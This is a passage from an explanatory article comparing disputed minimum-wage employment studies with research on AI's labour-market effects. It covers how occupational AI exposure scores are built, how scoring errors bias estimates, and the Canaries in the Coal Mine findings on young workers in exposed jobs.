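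Many of the 138 increases also came soon after another increase in the same state. This can create a false pre-trend, because the "before" period of the later increase contains the effects of the earlier one. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez kept only the 80 increases that were at least five years apart, the pre-trend disappeared and most of the estimated losses grew.

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez make their last change to Dube and Lindner's restaurant estimate, an own-wage elasticity of −0.03 that also gives populous states more weight. Weighting states equally changes the elasticity to −0.38, with a standard error of 0.16. Without California and New York, it is −0.43 with population weights and −0.51 with equal weights. Dube and Lindner had tried giving each minimum wage increase the same influence, which produced 0.02, but according to Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, none of Dube and Lindner's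 checks dropped the population weights.

Weighting states by population estimates the effect for the average resident, while weighting them equally estimates it for the average state. Both are valid, and the gap between the estimates suggests that the effect differs between states. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez suggest that minimum wages bind less in the large cities of California and New York. But restaurant pay rose by 3.1 percent in the weighted sample with those two states and by only 2.4 percent without them, which is hard to reconcile with a less binding minimum. Stronger employer power in big cities or an unrelated local boom could also explain the difference.

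### How well the job losses hold up

*Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (City Journal, 2026) reports that Dube criticised the new paper on the social network X, and that the econometrician Jonathan Roth suggested pre-trends may be a bigger problem than the paper's charts imply. The article also raises the question of why residents leave. Dividing employment by population hides part of the minimum wage's effect if people leave because a higher minimum made them lose their jobs. But if they leave because of housing costs, dividing by population is a sensible correction, and those costs explain part of the fall in total employment.

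The size of the population change favours the second reading. A loss of 0.8 percent of residents is almost as large as the number of jobs the increases directly affected, which equals 0.9 to 1.0 percent of the population. It is hard to believe that nearly one person moved away for every job whose wage the law raised. The restaurant results do not depend on this argument, because Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez find significant losses of 0.9 to 1.2 percent there even when they divide by the current population. These results are their most persuasive evidence. Dube and Lindner's result for restaurants differs partly because they selected different increases. Only 38 of their 60 match one of the 80 in the other study.

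Dube's *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* (June 2026) offers a simpler comparison. Since 2013, 30 states have raised their minimum wages, to an average of $14.44 by 2025, while 20 have stayed at the federal $7.25. By 2023–2025, restaurant pay had grown 7.7 percent more in the first group, and restaurant jobs per resident had grown 0.3 percent more, give or take 3.3 points. A comparison of adjacent border counties showed a 4.2 percent gain in pay and a 0.5 percent loss of jobs. A synthetic control, which reweights the 20 unchanged states to match the other 30 before 2014, showed a 7.2 percent gain in pay and a 0.6 percent loss of jobs.

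All three estimates are close to zero, and results were similar in the 12 states, out of the 30, that voted for Donald Trump in 2024. But the first comparison divides by current population and weights states by size, both disputed choices. Its confidence interval is also wide enough to include a 3 percent loss of jobs. With a 7.7 percent gain in pay, that loss would mean an own-wage elasticity of about −0.4, close to what Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found with equal weights. The comparison is strong evidence against job losses large enough to cancel out the gain in pay, but not against moderate ones.

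### One law in California, two answers

The current dispute concerns a California law that raised the minimum wage in large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour in April 2024. According to Altiorem's *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, the law covers chains with at least 60 US locations, while independent restaurants could still pay $16. The new minimum was about 77 percent of the state's median hourly wage, an unusually high share.

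*Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (Clemens, Edwards and Meer) found that the state's fast-food employment fell 2.7 percent relative to the rest of the country between September 2023, when the wage law passed, and September 2024. Adjusting for earlier trends raised the estimated loss to 3.2 percent, or about 18,000 jobs. A revised version, *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), used two government datasets. It estimated losses of 3 percent in one and 1.5 percent in the other after one year, and about 3.5 percent in both after two years.

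*Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) used the same two government sources but found much smaller losses. A University of California, Berkeley team led by Michael Reich found none, using data from job postings, payroll software and mobile phone locations, according to Fortune (2026). The table's pay estimate for Clemens and colleagues comes from Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), and the figures marked with an asterisk were calculated by simple arithmetic.

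| | Change in pay | Change in employment | Own-wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, first version | about +8% | −2.3 to −3.9% | −0.3 to −0.5* |
| Dube, ordinary difference-in-differences | about +7% | −1.3%* | −0.19 |
| Dube, synthetic difference-in-differences | about +7% | −0.3%* | −0.04 |
| Reich's team | +11% | no reduction | not negative* |

Neither side finds catastrophic job losses or an elasticity near −1. They disagree mostly about what fast-food employment in California would have been without the law. Both Clemens and colleagues and Dube tried to correct for earlier trends, but this moved their estimates in opposite directions. Clemens and colleagues' adjustment increased the estimated loss from 2.7 to 3.2 percent. Dube reweighted the other states to match California's path before the law, which shrank the elasticity from −0.19 to −0.04. The two sides'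 results still overlap. Dube's elasticities ranged from −0.29 to +0.26 across 32 specifications. The revised paper by Clemens and colleagues found a one-year loss of 1.5 percent, which implies an elasticity of about −0.2 if pay rose by 8 percent.

Dube also found that far fewer workers left their jobs after the increase, as monopsony models predict. This supports monopsony but doesn't show how employment changed, since employers may lose fewer workers and still employ fewer people.

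The teams disagree about prices too. Reich's team used menu prices from the delivery company DoorDash and estimated an increase of about 1.5 percent. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, estimated an increase of 3.3 to 3.6 percent, but their figure covers all food eaten away from home in four metropolitan areas. They attribute part of that increase to full-service restaurants, which the law does not cover. The Cato Institute's *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, a summary of Clemens and colleagues' first paper, lists hours among the subjects for future research.

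### What AI researchers can learn from this

A forecast about AI and jobs should name the occupations, the comparison group, the direction and size of the expected percentage difference, and the quarter by which it should appear. Card and Krueger could test the standard prediction about minimum wages because older estimates implied a job loss of a specific size. A forecast that AI will "transform" office work is too vague to test this way. The starting date also matters, since employers in California may have reacted between September 2023, when the law passed, and April 2024, when it took effect.

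Before looking for a treatment's effects, researchers should also show that the treatment happened. Card and Krueger first established that starting pay had risen in New Jersey. In Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's economy-wide estimates, minimum wage increases had no measurable effect on average earnings. Their own-wage elasticities, which divide the effect on employment by the effect on earnings, therefore have a denominator close to zero. One of these is −704, with a standard error of about 92,000. In AI research, the corresponding first step is to measure adoption. If the workers in a highly exposed occupation rarely use AI and their employers have not automated any of their tasks, a fall in their employment probably has another cause. A null result for such an occupation is also uninformative about the effects of using AI.

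The payroll records that Richard Berman publicised in 1995 were of limited use while other economists could not examine them. Cengiz and colleagues published their data and code, so their critics could change one choice at a time and see which ones changed the results. Dube and Lindner did not provide data and code for their review, so Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez had to reconstruct the analysis, though they matched the main estimates almost exactly. Many AI researchers rely on private payroll data or chatbot logs that they cannot release, but they can still publish their code and report every reasonable specification, as Dube did with the 32 specifications for California.

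Economists have argued for much of the past thirty years about which comparison groups to use in minimum wage studies, and studies of AI face the same problem. The 35 states that raised their minimum wages already had different trends from other states in the 1980s, and adding data from those years changed an elasticity estimate from +0.13 to −0.76. Occupations that are highly exposed to AI may also have had different trends before 2022. Researchers can extend the data backwards, try several comparison groups and check for apparent effects where there should be none, such as in jobs that AI cannot do. If the estimate changes sign between two plausible comparison groups, they should report it.

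Economists should be willing to revise their theory, too. After the New Jersey study, the Nobel laureate James Buchanan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that "no self-respecting economist would claim that increases in the minimum wage increase employment". But monopsony models already explained how a higher minimum wage could increase employment, and they also made predictions about turnover that economists could test separately. Theories of AI and employment make additional predictions too. If AI creates jobs by making products cheaper, prices should fall and sales should rise. If it displaces workers mainly because employers hire fewer people, hiring should fall before layoffs increase.

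The effects of small minimum wage increases may not predict the effects of large ones. Critics of the null results have argued that typical increases were too small to have a detectable effect, and that inflation eroded them before firms had time to replace workers with machines. *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* studied much larger cumulative increases, of 87.5 percent in California and 107 percent in New York over seven and a half years, and found no job losses. This is still weak evidence about an increase to twice the median wage, because in the monopsony model a high enough minimum reduces employment. Similarly, a null result from the first years of chatbots does not show that systems able to do most of a job would have no effect, and researchers cannot simply scale up a loss among a few exposed occupations to the whole economy.

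### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A minimum wage law specifies the amount, the date and the employers it covers, and researchers can check how far wages rose. AI use has no comparable unit of measurement because the technology's capabilities and price keep changing. Workers who used AI in 2023 and in 2026 were using different tools. Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been growing faster than those that don't. Economists therefore look for events with a known date that changed access to AI for some workers or firms but not for others.

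AI research has no comparison state like Pennsylvania either, since the main AI products reached every American state at about the same time. A closer parallel is a national minimum wage, such as the one Germany introduced in 2015. Dube and Lindner explain that economists usually study such laws by comparing regions, firms or workers according to how strongly the law affected them. The regression is the usual one for difference-in-differences, except that the yes-or-no treatment is replaced by a measure of the law's bite, such as the share of a region's workers who earned less than the new minimum beforehand. Many studies of AI and employment use the same regression, with occupations as the groups and an AI exposure score in place of the bite.

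Studies that compare groups by their exposure to AI share a weakness with minimum wage studies that compare low-wage and high-wage regions, because the groups being compared also differ in many other ways. *Does regional variation in wage levels identify the effects of a national minimum wage?* (Haanwinckel, 2023) examines how the regional comparisons can fail. For example, technology that raises the demand for skilled workers may distort the results because it affects wages and jobs differently in the two kinds of region. AI exposure is also harder to measure than a minimum wage's bite, which is how high the minimum is relative to local wages. Economists can calculate the bite from wage records and the text of the law, but an AI exposure score requires a judgement about which tasks AI can do, and that judgement can become outdated when a new model is released.

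## How jobs are scored for exposure to AI

Researchers usually score an occupation's exposure to AI by breaking it into tasks, rating each one and averaging the ratings. Most use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists about 19,000 tasks for roughly 1,000 occupations. For online merchants, one task is e-mailing customers to confirm a purchase.

### Rating what AI could do

The most widely used score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, which the journal Science published in 2024. They asked whether access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half. The quality also had to stay the same, meaning that whoever received the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Raters put each task into one of three categories:

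- E0, no exposure: the model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot on its own would at least halve the time.
- E2, exposure with extra software: a chatbot alone would not halve the time, but software built on a language model could. This category includes tasks for which AI has to process images.

An occupation's main score, called beta, counts E2 tasks at half weight:

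β = share of tasks rated E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks rated E2

Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0. Beta is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. A strict version that counts only E1 gives 0.3, and a broad version that counts E2 in full gives 0.7. (The published scores also give tasks that O\*NET labels "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones.)

The half weight is meant to reflect the investment that E2 tasks still require. It is a judgement that no data can prove right. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses GPT-4's ratings from the original study to calculate how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 under each version.

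| Version | Weight on E2 | Ten-task example | US workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0.3 | 5.5 million |
| Middle (beta) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 36.2 million |
| Broad | 1 | 0.7 | 74.1 million |

A beta of 0.5 does not mean that AI could do half the job. If the ten tasks in the example take equal time and a chatbot halves the time for the three E1 tasks, it saves 15 percent of working hours. An occupation whose ten tasks were all E2 would also have a beta of 0.5, although a chatbot alone would not halve the time for any of them.

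Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. The human raters were the study's authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, and annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. Few would have had firsthand knowledge of most of the occupations. The human raters mainly rated general work activities, often without knowing which occupation each activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier who hands over cash and an online merchant who never meets the customer.

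People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 in 80.8 percent of cases. Each rated only about 15 percent of tasks as E1, so even random labels in those proportions would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between the two sets of E1 ratings was just 0.22, which implies that GPT-4 gave an E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people rated E1. The correlation for beta was 0.59. Agreement is higher for whole occupations because some of the errors in individual tasks cancel out.

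### Counting what people use AI for

Other researchers start from records of what people ask chatbots to do. The Anthropic Economic Index, published by the company that makes the chatbot Claude, matches anonymised conversations to O\*NET tasks. It also separates augmenting use, in which people collaborate with Claude, from automating use, in which they delegate a task to it. In a sample from November 2025, 52 percent of conversations were augmenting and 45 percent automating, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. In the same edition of the index, Anthropic reported that automating use dominates in requests that other companies' software sends directly to Claude.

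*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combined these data with the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues to create a score called observed exposure. A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in work-related Claude use and has a rating of E1 or E2. Its weight ranges from 0.5, if all the use is augmenting, to 1, if all of it is automating. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of the time workers spend on each.

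Suppose workers in the ten-task occupation delegate one of their E1 tasks to Claude and collaborate with it on two others. If all tasks take equal time, observed exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.2, compared with a beta of 0.5. Using Claude for an E0 task as well would not change the score.

Observed use of AI is far below its potential use. According to Anthropic's web version of the report, AI could speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but actual Claude use covers 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, are in occupations that score zero.

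A zero may occur because Claude cannot do the work, because workers have not tried Claude, or because they use a different product. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as E1, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign that anyone used Claude for it. The staff who do this work in medical practices may face legal restrictions or use specialised software that Anthropic cannot observe.

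Microsoft's score also accounts for whether the AI succeeded. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 US conversations with the company's chatbot Copilot from January to September 2024. They used a language model to identify which of 332 work activities matched what the user wanted and which matched what Copilot did. If someone asks how to repair a pump, the user's goal is to repair it, but Copilot's activity is explaining how. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

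An activity counts towards the score if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of Copilot use. Its contribution is the product of three numbers: the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and the activity's importance to the occupation. Hypothetical values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 would add 0.04 to the score. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated one score from users' goals and another from Copilot's actions, then averaged them. Interpreters, writers and customer service representatives were among the high-scoring occupations.

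Neither company's score directly measures how much the workers in an occupation use AI. A conversation about debugging code raises programmers' score even if the user is an accountant. Anthropic's score excludes non-work use, whereas the Copilot data come from a free consumer chatbot. The Copilot data are also more than two years old.

### How far the scores agree

Most scores designed for generative AI produce broadly similar rankings. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between their score and Eloundou's human ratings, and Mouchel and colleagues found one of 0.64 between observed exposure and beta. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) introduced an index that has correlations of 0.75 to 0.80 with other measures of exposure to generative AI, but −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's 2017 automation probabilities. A researcher who used those probabilities to study chatbots would put many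 of the wrong occupations in the exposed group.

The scores agree partly because they share inputs. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that scores based on the same O\*NET descriptions can also share their errors. Observed exposure also uses the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues as a filter, so a task they wrongly rated E0 counts as zero in both measures.

Exposure scores match the ranking of occupations by AI use better than they match the amount of use. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage*, compared seven exposure scores with each occupation's share of Claude use. The rank correlations were between 0.49 and 0.64, but the ordinary correlations, which also depend on the size of the differences, were only 0.22 to 0.36. Programmers and software developers accounted for over 13 percent of use, far more than their exposure scores would predict.

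Clerical jobs show the opposite pattern. Proofreaders, payroll clerks, data entry keyers and legal secretaries had high exposure scores but much less Claude use than those scores predicted. Adhikari suggests that these workers depend on payroll and document systems that chatbots cannot easily connect to, and that compliance rules limit which tools they can use. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison does not test them.

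Yet data entry keyers have one of the highest scores for observed exposure, 67 percent, which is also based on Claude data. Adhikari measured the volume of use, while Massenkoff and McCrory measured how much of the job consists of tasks that pass a minimum level of use. They also included requests sent by companies' software, which is how a business would probably automate data entry. Researchers using Anthropic's data could therefore classify data entry keyers as either barely or highly affected, depending on which measure they choose.

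Whether AI appears to affect mainly well-paid workers also depends on the score used. Exposure clearly rises with pay in Eloundou's ratings, but the correlation between pay and the Copilot score is only 0.13 when each occupation is weighted by its number of workers. Tomlinson and colleagues think part of this difference may arise because earlier studies gave every occupation equal weight.

### Whose use the platforms record

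A platform's data also reflect who its customers are. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of US employment but account for 32 percent of conversations on Claude's consumer service and 52 percent of its enterprise use. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of employment and account for 0.7 percent of conversations.

Yin and Ogut adjusted observed exposure to weight each occupation by its share of employment instead of its share of conversations. In the original ranking, statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries were among the most exposed. After the adjustment, the top occupations were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

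The adjustment biases the new ranking towards large occupations. If Yin and Ogut applied it to a score based purely on conversation shares, the result would be each occupation's share of employment. Cashiers' high rank is therefore weak evidence that AI can do much of their work. The adjustment may also overstate how much the number of users affects the original score, because a task gains nothing from further use once it has passed the minimum of 100. But the mix of users still affects which tasks reach that minimum.

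Worker surveys provide a separate check on the platform measures because they include people who do not use AI. Yin and Ogut compared the platform measures with a national survey that asks workers whether they use AI at work, and the correlations were all 0.41 or lower. Part of the mismatch comes from how software assigns conversations to tasks. Yin and Ogut cite research in which software assigned more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations to editing written materials, a task found in occupations that employ only 1.6 percent of workers.

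Massenkoff and McCrory saw some validation of their score in official job projections, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects slightly slower growth in occupations with higher observed exposure. This is a weak test because the projections are not independent of exposure scores. BLS used scores from Eloundou and from Felten, another researcher, to decide which occupations to examine for effects of AI. The result also depends on the measure used. Yin and Ogut calculated that an increase of one standard deviation in observed exposure is associated with projected ten-year growth that is 0.70 percentage points lower, or 0.38 points lower after their adjustment. When they used workers' own reports of AI use instead, projected growth was 1.67 points higher.

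User bases also change over time. Between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, 14 months apart, 41.8 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute this mainly to new products, such as the programming tool Claude Code, that brought in different users. Better models probably contributed, and the data are not enough to fully separate the two effects.

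### Replacement, help and ageing scores

Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not say whether AI would replace workers or help them. In August 2026 BLS published four categories of exposure, from low to very high, which combine five existing measures. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, BLS warns that the categories do not forecast employment or wages, or estimate how many workers AI will replace.

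Anthropic's split between automating and augmenting use does not show whether jobs will be lost, because it describes how someone uses a chatbot, not how the employer responds. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which automated a core task of bank tellers. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose. Augmenting use can reduce employment if five people working with AI can do what six did before and demand does not grow. Massenkoff and McCrory count augmenting use at half weight, which assumes that it poses less risk to workers. This assumption is reasonable but untested.

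Scores also treat tasks as independent, but a worker who has to check every AI-written document may save little time overall, even if AI produces the drafts instantly.

Scores based on what AI could do become outdated as models improve. Eloundou's raters judged the models available in early 2023, and BLS notes that none of the three measures of this kind it uses covers capabilities after mid-2023. Economists were still using the 2023 ratings in 2026. Dominski and Lee (2025) built a score that changes over time by using newer models to assess the tasks.

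Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the tasks again, this time for an AI agent that can browse the web and use office software. In the version of their index that they adjusted to fit Claude use, market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86, but court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. The falls must come from changes in method, because AI did not get worse at helping court reporters. One change was an instruction to base each rating on the part of the task that takes the most time. Scores also varied substantially with the model that did the rating in work by Yin, Vu and Persico, which Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes.

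### What errors in a score do to an estimate

Random scoring errors usually pull an estimate towards zero. In the invented example of difference-in-differences, employment started at 100 in both groups, then fell to 96 in the exposed group and rose to 104 in the less exposed group, an effect of −8. Now suppose the score misclassifies a random fifth of the workers in each group. Measured employment is then 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 104 = 97.6 in the supposedly exposed group and 102.4 in the other. The estimate shrinks to −4.8, although AI's effect has not changed. A null result may therefore mean that the score was too noisy to separate the groups.

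Most studies use the score itself instead of two groups. For that case, Yin and Ogut give the formula

estimate = true effect × λκ ÷ (λ²κ + 1)

Here κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the random error, and λ is the average rise in the score when true exposure rises by one unit. When λ = 1, the error is purely random. If κ is also 4, the estimate is 80 percent of the true effect, and more noise makes it smaller.

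When λ differs from 1, the estimate can be too large. Suppose a score captures only half of the true differences between occupations (λ = 0.5) and has little noise (κ = 10). The estimate is then 5 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.4, times the true effect. This is partly due to units, since a compressed score makes each point of exposure look more important. But after Yin and Ogut put ten platform-based scores on a common scale, the largest estimated effect on employment was still 1.9 times the smallest.

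Scoring errors are more serious when they are correlated with other causes of job losses. If a score overstates technology workers' exposure, and technology companies cut jobs because interest rates rose, the regression's estimate of AI's effect will include some of those cuts. It could show a loss even if AI had no effect. For scores based on AI conversations, collecting millions more from the same platform would not help, because its users would still be unrepresentative.

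Averaging several scores, or taking the middle one as BLS does, reduces errors only to the extent that they are independent. Errors that the scores share because they rely on O\*NET's task descriptions or Eloundou's ratings remain. Repeating an analysis with a rating-based score, a usage-based score and a worker survey is a better test, because these sources are less likely to be wrong about the same occupations.

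## Comparing employment in more and less exposed occupations

Economists can use exposure scores to sort occupations into groups and compare how employment changed in each. The best-known such comparison is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first released in August 2025 and revised since. Miners once took canaries underground because toxic gas affected the birds first, and the title suggests that AI may affect some workers before others.

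The August 2026 version finds no widespread job losses from AI across the economy, but it finds a large and growing employment gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this gap as a fact about the labour market, not a causal estimate, partly because exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT and the gap shrinks when they control for education.

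### Payroll records split by age and exposure

The data come from ADP, a payroll company whose customers employ over 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only the firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. This prevents new ADP customers from being counted as employment growth, but it also excludes firms that opened or closed during those years.

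ADP has a job title for about 70 percent of workers and maps more than 7,000 titles to standard occupations. When a title was missing, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the worker's title from another month if there was one. They then ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' beta score, based on GPT-4's ratings, and divided them into quintiles. The least exposed quintile includes cleaners, plumbers and home health aides. The most exposed includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers.

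The quintiles contain very different numbers of workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, which is based on the study, ranks occupations by exposure and counts each one equally, however many people work in it. In November 2022, the least exposed quintile contained 6.4 percent of the workers in the dashboard's sample and the most exposed contained 38.3 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also split workers into six age bands, from 22–25 to 50 and over, and use the older bands as a check. If demand for software had slumped, for example, employers would probably have cut programmers of all ages. A fall in employment only among the young suggests a cause that particularly affects beginners.

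AI is one such cause, but there are others, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Older workers are also an imperfect comparison group because AI may affect them too. If it makes experienced staff more valuable, part of the difference between the age bands comes from a gain for older workers.

### How the 19 percent gap arises

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the less exposed quintiles as the counterfactual. If employment in the two most exposed quintiles had kept pace, it would have reached 1.10 times its starting level instead of 0.89 times. It was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

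About half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group. The New Jersey minimum wage study had a similar weakness, since its estimate was positive mainly because employment fell in Pennsylvania. Attributing the whole gap to AI assumes that employers would otherwise have hired 10 percent more young people into exposed jobs. This is easier to believe because young workers in exposed occupations are the exception. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10 percent, and employment in every age band in the three less exposed quintiles grew by 5 to 16 percent.

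Total employment of 22 to 25-year-olds hardly changed, as the table shows.

| Workers aged 22–25 | Share in November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 57% | −11% | −6 points |
| Three less exposed quintiles | 43% | +10% | +4 points |
| All | 100% | −2% | −2 points |

Some of the growth in less exposed jobs may come from people who couldn't find work in more exposed ones, in which case the 19 percent overstates the loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers moved between exposure quintiles. But they measured moves within a firm, so a graduate who took a warehouse job after failing to find office work would count as an ordinary new hire.

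They also ran a regression on the percentage change in employment in each occupation, using firms with records since January 2018 and giving larger occupations more weight. The table gives the difference from the least exposed quintile in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Age | Fourth quintile | Most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5 (4.1) | −17.9 (3.6) |
| 26–30 | −6.4 (3.2) | −4.8 (3.3) |
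| 31–34 | −4.5 (2.8) | −1.4 (3.0) |
| 35–40 | +0.3 (2.6) | +0.1 (3.1) |
| 41–49 | +6.5 (3.0) | +3.1 (3.2) |
| 50 and over | +1.5 (2.7) | −0.9 (2.9) |

For the youngest workers in the most exposed quintile, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −25 to −11 points. For workers aged 35 to 40, it runs from about −6 to +6 points, which rules out a loss as large as the youngest workers' but not a loss of 5 points.

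Among the youngest workers, employment drops between the third and fourth quintiles of exposure rather than falling steadily as exposure rises. The second and third quintiles did about as well as the least exposed one, with differences of +3.9 and −1.3 points that are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest occupations in the third quintile include nurses, shop assistants and lorry drivers, while managers, analysts and clerks make up much of the fourth and fifth. The study therefore largely compares office work with other work, and anything else that made employers hire fewer young office workers after 2022 would produce a similar pattern.

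Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other exposure measures, including the one based on Copilot conversations. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by 10 to 13 percent with each measure. The result does not depend on one set of ratings, though most of these measures would rate office work as more exposed than manual work.

They also grouped states by how much their workers use Claude. In the states with the heaviest use, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent, and it fell least in the states with the lightest use. One would expect this if AI were the cause. But states with heavy Claude use probably also have large technology industries, and the fall was much greater in the West (21 percent) than in the South (7 percent).

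In the sample, 66 percent of young women work in the two most exposed quintiles, compared with 51 percent of young men. On the dashboard, young women's employment in the most exposed quintile has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year since November 2022, compared with 2.5 percent for young men. But women also did worse in the least exposed quintile, where their employment grew by 1.3 percent a year and men's by 2.7 percent. The gap between the two quintiles is therefore nearly the same for women (5.8 points a year) as for men (5.2 points).

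### Fewer young workers hired

Employment in an occupation can fall because more people leave or because fewer people join. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when a worker was at a firm where they had not been the month before, and a separation when a worker was no longer at a firm where they had been the month before. They divided each twelve-month total by the group's employment at the start of the period.

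Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for all ages and exposure levels. Among young people, the separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile of occupations as in the least exposed, so departures cannot explain the employment gap. The gap arose because hiring fell further in the most exposed occupations.

Employment in a group of workers can fall without any increase in layoffs. Suppose a firm has 100 young analysts, and each year 40 leave and it hires 40 to replace them. If departures then drop to 32 and hires to 28, the firm has 96 analysts a year later, even though fewer left. If AI is responsible, this is displacement through reduced hiring, and the people affected are mostly applicants who never appear in the firm's records.

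The cause is also harder to identify because hiring and separations affect each other. Firms hire partly to replace people who leave, so they need fewer recruits when workers stay longer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that a general hiring slowdown could hurt young people in exposed jobs the most, because those jobs often require a degree and more of the people who do them start work at 22 or later. However, they found a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree. They also cite research on unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, so layoffs may play a role that the ADP sample does not capture.

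### Automating and complementary use

If AI is replacing young workers, employment should fall most in occupations where people delegate whole tasks to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude as automating or augmenting (which they call "complementary"). They gave each occupation separate scores for automating, complementary and total use, and included all three in one regression.

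Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 9.8 percentage points less in occupations whose automating score was one standard deviation higher. The difference was 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 2 points in every older band. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment growth (+1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1), but it was associated with 2.4 points higher growth for workers aged 41 to 49. Replacing the March 2025 data with three later releases gave a similar automating estimate for the youngest workers, −8.4 points.

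This is more specific evidence of an AI effect than the comparison of quintiles, because a general slump in office work would not obviously hit occupations with more automating use harder. But the occupations with the highest complementary scores include registered nurses and general repair workers, whose employment depends on many things unrelated to chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar patterns after dropping occupations with little Claude use, which partly addresses this concern. The near-zero result for complementary use could mean either that such use does not reduce employment or that the index measures it poorly.

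Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge. To test this, they had a language model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for each kind. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and employment of older workers grew faster in those with high tacit scores. The pattern for codified knowledge was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, so it is hard to separate from education.

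### From 13 to 16 to 19 percent

The first version of the study, with data to July 2025, reported a relative decline of 13 percent for young workers in the most exposed occupations. A later version, with data to September 2025, reported 16 percent, and the August 2026 version reports 19 percent. The last figure measures something different from the first two, so the three together do not establish a steady rise.

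The 13 and 16 percent came from a regression that compares young workers within the same firm:

log(expected employment) = αf,q + βf,t + γq,t

Here f is the firm, q the exposure quintile and t the month. The fixed effect α allows for permanent differences in how many young people a firm employs in each quintile. The fixed effect β absorbs anything that changes a firm's employment of young workers equally across quintiles in a given month, such as a bank's hiring freeze that covers both cleaners and analysts. The coefficient γ is the remaining difference between a quintile and the least exposed one.

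The 19 percent figure comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, without adjusting for what happened at individual firms. The comparable figure for July 2025 was 15 percent, so the gap did widen. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

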